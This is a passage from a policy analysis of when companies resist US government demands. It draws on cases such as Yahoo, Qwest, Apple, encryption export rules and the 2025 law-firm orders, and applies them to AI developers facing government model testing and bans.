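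The regulators have since become more receptive to objections from banks. In February 2026 the OCC proposed a new appeals board, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Challenging Banking Agency Examination Results*. The law firm Cravath (2026) told banks that this was the "ideal time" to push back against examiners who were wrong or out of step with their own leaders. Cravath was partly advertising its services, but the advice makes sense because a bank risks less by objecting when it expects senior officials to agree. Developers might similarly become more willing to object under officials who dislike restrictions on AI, even if the law did not change.

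### Contractors, taxes and bargaining power

Federal contractors' taxes offer a different test, because companies have some choice about how far to legally reduce what they owe. Mills, Nutter and Schwab (2013), in *The Effect of Political Sensitivity and Bargaining Power on Taxes*, examined whether contractors held back to avoid political trouble. They scored companies on how visible their federal contracts made them and how much they relied on revenue from them. Companies with higher scores paid more federal tax than otherwise similar companies, but the effect was smaller for those with more bargaining power.

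This result supports the dependence view because it suggests that companies that rely on the government pay more tax than they have to in order to avoid criticism, even when no contract depends directly on their taxes. But the result comes from a statistical comparison of companies, without direct observation of anyone deciding to pay more. Dependent contractors may have had fewer opportunities to avoid tax for reasons the comparison did not account for.

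Among AI developers, xAI is the closest match, though the government also needs SpaceX's rockets, which gives the company bargaining power. The study applies less to Anthropic and OpenAI, because the threats that matter most to them do not depend on federal revenue. Its finding about bargaining power is more relevant to them because it supports the idea that a developer with a clear technical lead can get better terms.

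### What changes when there is no procedure

Banks have legal protections when they appeal a supervisor's decision, while the June order gives developers no comparable appeal. According to the FDIC, the 1994 law requires safeguards against retaliation and requires the official who hears an appeal to be independent of the one who made the decision. The Federal Reserve's *Guidelines for Appeals of Material Supervisory Determinations* are meant to give institutions the same appeal rights in every district.

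A developer could be less willing to refuse a request because it cannot find out exactly what would satisfy officials. If they punish it for refusing, it has to negotiate with them or sue, and no ombudsman will check whether they have retaliated. Parrillo found that uncertainty gave companies a strong reason to follow any hint of what an agency wanted.

But the lack of procedure also gives a developer reasons to refuse. A bank cannot opt out of examinations, but a developer that declines a test breaks no law. Officials who want to punish it must use powers Congress designed for other purposes, and a court may find that they misused those powers, as Judge Lin did in the Pentagon case.

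An appeals process might not change developers' behaviour much. Banks had one for nearly two decades and hardly used it. The OCC also usually expects a bank to comply while its appeal is pending, so an appeal does not spare the bank the immediate burden. An appeal would help a developer more if it suspended the order, which Makena's manufacturer in effect achieved by asking for a hearing.

The small number of frontier developers also matters. Parrillo found that when an agency makes an exception for one company, competitors call it unfair and ask for the same treatment, so officials often refuse exceptions altogether. After banning Fable, officials would have found it awkward to let OpenAI launch a similarly capable model without restrictions. OpenAI may therefore have had little chance of negotiating its way out of a limited launch, however good its relations with the government.

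## When firms have resisted, and what it cost them

Large companies sometimes refuse requests from the American government, even over national security. The best-documented cases come from outside AI. They are famous partly because a company refused, so they cannot be used to estimate how often companies resist. But the cases differ in what officials wanted and what those officials could do to the company, so comparing them helps identify when a company is likely to refuse.

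### Yahoo in the secret court

The Protect America Act of 2007 let officials order internet companies to hand over the communications of people reasonably believed to be abroad, without a warrant for each person. Yahoo refused, arguing that the orders violated its users' constitutional rights. The government took the company to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works in secret, and won in April 2008.

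After Yahoo decided to appeal, the government threatened it with a fine of $250,000 a day, and the company began to comply, according to The Week's *Yahoo was told to give user data to U.S. government*. The daily fine was to double each week, DW's *US threatened Yahoo fines on emails* (2014) reported, so the total would have reached about $7.2 billion, a full year's revenue for Yahoo, after 12 weeks. Without the doubling, a year of fines would have come to just over 1% of that revenue. The appeals court took more than three months to rule, and Yahoo lost.

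Yahoo earned most of its money from advertising, so officials had few government contracts to cancel. A court order gave them a stronger threat than canceling contracts would have.

Secrecy also kept Yahoo from asking its users for support or getting credit for the fight. When Edward Snowden's leaks exposed the surveillance programme PRISM in 2013, Yahoo appeared on the list of participating companies. The public learned of the threatened fines only in September 2014, when the court released the documents. A company that fights and loses can also make refusal harder for other companies. Before then, the government had shown papers from Yahoo's case to other technology companies, with the court's permission, to persuade them to hand over data, according to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*.

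### Qwest's disputed losses

The telephone company Qwest refused a request made without a court order. USA Today reported in 2006 that it had declined to give the NSA its customers' calling records after the attacks of September 11, 2001, while larger competitors had agreed. Two of those competitors disputed the report.

Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's former chief executive, claimed that the NSA had withheld contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars because the company had refused an even earlier request. He said the NSA made that request in February 2001 and that he considered it illegal. He made the claim while defending himself against insider trading charges, arguing that when he sold his shares, he had expected secret government contracts to raise Qwest's revenue. The judge kept most of the classified evidence out of the trial, and a jury convicted Nacchio in 2007.

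Qwest may have lost the contracts for ordinary reasons, and the government has never confirmed any retaliation. Even if Nacchio was right, the loss was modest for a company with annual revenue above $15 billion.

Complying also carried legal risk. Customers brought dozens of lawsuits against telephone companies accused of helping the NSA conduct surveillance without warrants, and the companies remained exposed to liability until Congress gave them immunity in 2008. AI developers face much less of this risk when they let officials test a model, because a test need not reveal anything about their customers.

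### Software makers and the export rules

In the 1990s the government used export controls to limit strong encryption, much as it later used them against Fable. Companies could generally export mass-market encryption software only with 40-bit keys, which an attacker could break by trying every possible key. In late 1996 the Clinton administration offered to let companies export products with 56-bit keys, which take 65,536 times as many guesses, if they promised to develop key recovery within two years. Key recovery would give police with legal authority a way to obtain the key to a customer's encrypted data.

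Many large software companies earned around half their revenue abroad, so they badly needed the licences. Digital Equipment, Cylink and Trusted Information Systems were among the first to accept the government's terms, and IBM organised an alliance of companies to develop key recovery. The makers of the encryption program PGP instead got around the rules by publishing its source code as a printed book, which the rules did not cover. Volunteers in Europe then scanned the code back into a computer.

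Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student with no export business to lose, filed the best-known lawsuit in February 1995, seeking the right to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled in May 1999 that the export rules unconstitutionally restrained his speech, but then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the court ruled again.

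Key recovery never became standard, so the companies that promised it probably gave up less than they had feared. A company that expects a policy to fail may prefer to promise to comply and then wait. But the promise also helps officials present the policy as workable.

### Apple and the locked iPhone

In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI open an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The order required Apple to write software that removed the limits on guessing the phone's passcode. It rested on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue the orders they need to carry out their work. Apple publicly refused the same day and later asked the court to cancel the order.

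The FBI wanted help unlocking a single phone, but Apple argued that the software this required would endanger every iPhone owner. Government lawyers replied that the company was protecting its business model and its brand. Both claims could be true, since Apple marketed its phones partly as secure.

Google, Microsoft and Facebook supported Apple in court, but in a Pew poll 51% of Americans said Apple should unlock the phone, while 38% said it should not. In March the FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on the dispute. Apple paid legal fees and faced some criticism, but no one has traced any important loss of business to the dispute.

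### Why technology companies resisted, and what has changed

Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who later analysed the order against Fable, used Apple's case to explain this kind of resistance. His *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018) argued that companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook had financial and ideological reasons to resist requests for users' data. Customers, especially those abroad, might leave a company that seemed too close to the NSA, and many executives and engineers believed in privacy.

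Rozenshtein described three ways companies resisted: they insisted on formal procedure and went to court, designed products that were harder to search, and tried to win over Congress and the public. Apple did all three in 2016, and Rozenshtein expected its fight to be the "likely new normal". *Developments in the Law* (2018), in the Harvard Law Review, built on his account and stressed how much power companies had when choosing whether to cooperate or resist.

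By 2025 Apple was less willing to resist, at least in dealings with the White House. That October it removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, on the day Attorney General Pam Bondi demanded it. Apple cited safety risks to officers. It had less reason to resist than in 2016 because the app belonged to someone else, and refusing was riskier because Apple imported most of its phones and the administration controlled tariffs.

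The financial motive to resist that Rozenshtein describes is also weaker for AI developers. Customers have a personal reason to object when the government wants to read their messages, but they may find it reassuring when the government wants to test a chatbot they use. They would have more reason to object to a request to withdraw or limit the chatbot, because they would lose something they use.

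Apple could hinder officials by building a phone that it couldn't open itself, but a developer that runs its model on its own servers can always switch the model off when officials tell it to. The closest AI equivalent to Apple's design is publishing a model's weights, because nobody can recall every copy.

### The law firms that sued and the firms that settled

In March and April 2025 President Trump signed orders against five large law firms because of lawyers they had hired and cases they had taken. The orders suspended the firms' security clearances, restricted their access to federal buildings and officials, and required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired any of the firms (CBS News, *DOJ asks appeals court to restore Trump's executive orders targeting law firms*).

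The disclosure rule threatened the law firms' income through their clients, much as Hegseth's contractor ban later threatened Anthropic's. Perkins Coie, the first firm targeted, told the court that its 15 largest clients provided nearly a quarter of its revenue and that most of them held or sought government contracts.

Perkins Coie, WilmerHale, Jenner & Block and Susman Godfrey sued over Trump's executive orders against them. Paul Weiss instead pledged $40 million of free legal work for causes the administration supported, and Trump withdrew his order against it. Eight more firms made deals to avoid similar orders. CBS News' *Justice Department moves to drop defense of Trump's executive orders* put the total value of the free work at hundreds of millions of dollars.

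Paul Weiss had annual revenue of about $2.6 billion, so its pledge was worth about 1.5% of one year's revenue. If the order had created even a 6% chance of losing a quarter of that revenue for a year, the deal would have been worthwhile financially. This calculation leaves out the firm's reputation for independence, which matters to clients who might need a lawyer against the government.

Perkins Coie sued on March 11, 2025, and the next day Judge Beryl Howell blocked much of the order. She compared it to the Queen of Hearts shouting "Off with their heads!", as quoted in Techdirt's *Judge To Trump* (2025). All four firms that sued eventually won, before judges appointed by presidents of both parties, according to The Daily Record's *US appeals court questions Trump’s push to punish major law firms* (2026).

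The government's appeal is unresolved. On March 2, 2026, the Justice Department moved to drop it, then reversed itself the next day without giving a reason. The department argues that the president may decide who holds a security clearance and that courts have interfered with his powers. A three-judge panel heard the case on May 14. Paul Clement, who represents the firms, told the judges that lawyers cannot serve clients while "walking on eggshells for fear of reprisals" (Associated Press, *Law firms urge appeals court to keep blocking Trump’s sanctions against them*, 2026). The panel had apparently still not ruled on November 19, when Clement discussed a possible appeal to the Supreme Court if the judges split (Simson, *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*, 2026).

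By July 2026, the firms that settled were facing Justice Department subpoenas for messages about their deals and for testimony from their leaders, according to Law360's *DOJ Unveils Law Firm Subpoenas In ABA Docs Bid Fight*. Microsoft had also moved a case from Simpson Thacher, which settled, to Jenner & Block, which sued. But Masnick, who runs Techdirt and is a fierce critic of the deals, reported that the legal journalist David Lat had recently said things had not gone too badly for the settling firms. Masnick added that it was unclear whether much of the promised work had ever taken place.

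Trump lost every case in the lower courts, but his orders probably still changed firms' behaviour. Masnick also cited Lat's finding that the largest firms are mostly absent from lawsuits against the administration. Law360's *Boutique Firms Emerge As Trump Admin's 'Achilles' Heel'* reports that small firms have taken on many of these cases because they are less afraid of retribution. A punishment can therefore deter other companies even after judges find it illegal.

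More evidence may emerge about how officials obtained the deals, because in November a federal judge ordered the White House to produce records about them (Knezevich 2026, *White House Ordered To Provide Docs On BigLaw Deals*).

### The law on informal threats

The law firms could challenge signed orders, but courts can also stop officials who only hint at punishment. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor at least 35 notices listing publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The notices thanked him for his "cooperation" and usually reminded him that the commission could recommend prosecution. A police officer then visited to ask what he had done about the listed publications. The distributor withdrew them, and four publishers sued.

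The commission argued that it could not punish anyone and was only giving advice. The Court accepted that the distributor would have broken no law by ignoring the notices, but held that his compliance was not voluntary. "People do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats," it wrote. Critics make a similar argument about voluntary AI testing.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's top insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, had told executives of Lloyd's of London that she would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The justices unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation.

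A plaintiff in such a case must show that a reasonable person could have understood the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of adverse government action. Judges consider the official's tone and powers, any mention of consequences, and how the recipient reacted. The threat can be implicit, and an offer to overlook violations in return for compliance can also count. The plaintiff must also show that the official made the threat to punish or suppress speech.

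An AI developer could often meet the first requirement, because a call from a commerce secretary who has just banned a competitor's model sounds threatening even if he is polite. The second would be much harder to meet, because an official who wants to test a model for hacking ability, or delay its launch, is not obviously trying to silence anyone. The developer might argue that the model's answers are speech, as Legion Legaltech did when it challenged the Fable order. It has a more familiar claim if officials punish it for criticising them, as Judge Lin found in the Pentagon dispute. The developer may therefore be better protected if it objects publicly than if it refuses quietly.

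*Bantam Books* also helps explain why so few companies challenge small requests. The Court observed that a distributor who cannot sell a few titles is unlikely to lose enough money to sue, whereas the publisher has more at stake. If officials told a cloud company to stop selling Claude, Anthropic would be in the publisher's position and could sue. But if they ask a developer for a test that is only a small burden, nobody else has a larger stake, so probably nobody will challenge the request, even if it was improper.

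### How long relief takes

Developers recover much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, so a court victory that comes slowly may be worth little. The table compares how long courts took in several cases with the six months in which a hypothetical model earns all its revenue. The Perkins Coie dates come from States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

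| Case and result | Time after the lawsuit began | Compared with a six-month sales life |
|---|---|---|
| Perkins Coie: judge blocks much of the order | 1 day | Under 1% |
| Anthropic: injunction against the broad Pentagon measures takes effect | 24 days | 13% |
| Perkins Coie: judge strikes down the order | 52 days | 29% |
| Bernstein: appeals court rules for him | Just over 4 years | 8 times as long |
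| NRA: Supreme Court lets its claim proceed | About 6 years | 12 times as long |

Even then, the NRA did not recover any money from Vullo. In July 2025 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, granted her qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless the law was clearly against them when they acted. The court reasoned that no earlier case had clearly forbidden pressure aimed at a business activity such as underwriting, according to Insurance Business' *NRA loses First Amendment appeal as court shields NY regulator*. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision in February 2026. A judge can still order officials to stop making an illegal threat, but immunity means they risk little personally by making one.

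Formal orders usually bring faster relief, because a company that has received only a phone call first has to prove what the official said.

### Why national security makes it harder

Judges are reluctant to second-guess officials on national security, partly because they lack the information and a mistake could be disastrous. The D.C. Circuit found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a risk, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The court also rejected the claim that Anthropic had been denied due process, because the Pentagon had promptly explained its decision and let the company contest it.

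Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She warned that contractors would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

Officials may also have several laws to choose from. The law behind the designation that Lin set aside requires the risk to come from an adversary, but the one the D.C. Circuit considered covers "any person" who might manipulate a product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer pointed out that the government only had to win once to create risks for everyone involved.

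Companies sometimes win even when the government invokes national security. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, about two weeks after the government first went to court. Four judges also rejected the orders against the law firms, even though those orders dealt partly with security clearances. The appeals panel in that case also seemed somewhat sceptical of the government, according to ABA Journal. But a company cannot predict how much its judges will defer to officials, which weakens its position in negotiations.

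### When resistance makes sense

Under the decision rule used earlier, five conditions should make refusal more likely:

- The demand damages the company's main product or public identity, which raises the cost of complying.
- The likely penalty is small compared with revenue.
- A court can act quickly, which shortens the penalty.
- Customers, staff or rivals take the company's side, so it loses less business and officials pay a higher political price.
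- The order is formal enough to challenge.

| Case | Damages product or identity | Small penalty | Fast court relief | Visible allies | Formal order | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | Partly | No, once it doubled | No | No | Yes | Fought, then complied |
| Qwest | Partly | Probably | No | No | No | Refused |
| Software makers | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Some promised key recovery |
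| Apple, 2016 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Law firms | Yes | No | Yes | Some | Yes, for five | Four sued, nine settled |

The threat to its product or identity helps explain why Apple fought so hard over one phone. But such a threat is not enough on its own to make a firm resist. Key recovery would have weakened the software makers' products, and many of them promised it anyway. Independence was part of the service the law firms sold, and nine of them bargained over it.

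The size of the penalty is the explanation that best fits these cases. Yahoo stopped refusing when its potential loss started doubling, and Apple faced no comparable threat. Penalty size may also explain why some law firms settled and others sued. Most of the nine that settled earned a large share of their income from mergers and other deals that often need approval from federal agencies. Clients seeking that approval have more reason to drop a lawyer whom officials dislike. Susman Godfrey only litigates, and the other three firms that sued also had large litigation practices. But these four firms may also have cared more about the principle, and outsiders can't separate the two motives.

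The courts acted quickly, but that did not keep Paul Weiss from making a deal. Judge Howell had blocked much of the Perkins Coie order the week before. Paul Weiss could expect to win in court but did not think that winning would save its business. Its chairman told staff that the order could have destroyed the firm and that competitors were trying to take its clients and lawyers.

Support matters most when it comes from those who might otherwise profit from a company's trouble. Apple's main rivals publicly defended it, although most of the public did not. More than 500 law firms signed a brief supporting Perkins Coie, as did conservative groups such as the Washington Legal Foundation, according to Morgan (2026). But most of the largest firms, which were best placed to take Perkins Coie's clients, did not sign.

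The evidence is mixed on whether formal requests are harder to refuse. Qwest refused partly because the request came without a court order, and a company that declines an informal request breaks no law. But once officials retaliate, a formal order is easier to fight, so an informal request is harder to keep refusing.

### Anthropic and OpenAI under the same conditions

Most of the conditions held when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms. The company had built its identity on safety, the contract was small, and the government punished it with written orders that a court could review. Microsoft supported it in court, and the trade association CCIA later criticised the ruling against it. The main exception was the threatened penalty, which was severe until the San Francisco court blocked the broad contractor ban.

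The request to withdraw Fable met fewer of these conditions. It targeted Anthropic's best product, but no court could have intervened within 90 minutes, and Amazon and other companies had raised the alarm themselves. Anthropic would therefore have been expected to comply, so it either cared unusually strongly about the principle or underestimated what the government would do. The formal order that evening gave the company something to challenge, but it also made refusing far riskier.

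OpenAI had still less reason to refuse. Officials wanted to limit GPT-5.6 for a few weeks, which would delay revenue but not change the product. The government had published no order that OpenAI could challenge. If the government had banned OpenAI's model, Anthropic would have gained customers, and the ban on Fable had just shown how large the penalty could be. Apple might well have complied in the same position, as its quick removal of ICEBlock suggests.

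Ordinary pre-release tests meet almost none of the conditions for resistance. They don't damage the product, customers have little reason to object, and there is usually no order to challenge in court. Resistance would become more likely if officials asked for a model's weights, kept the developer's engineers away from the model for a month, or published findings that frightened customers. The August framework, as leaked, already comes close to keeping engineers away for that long.
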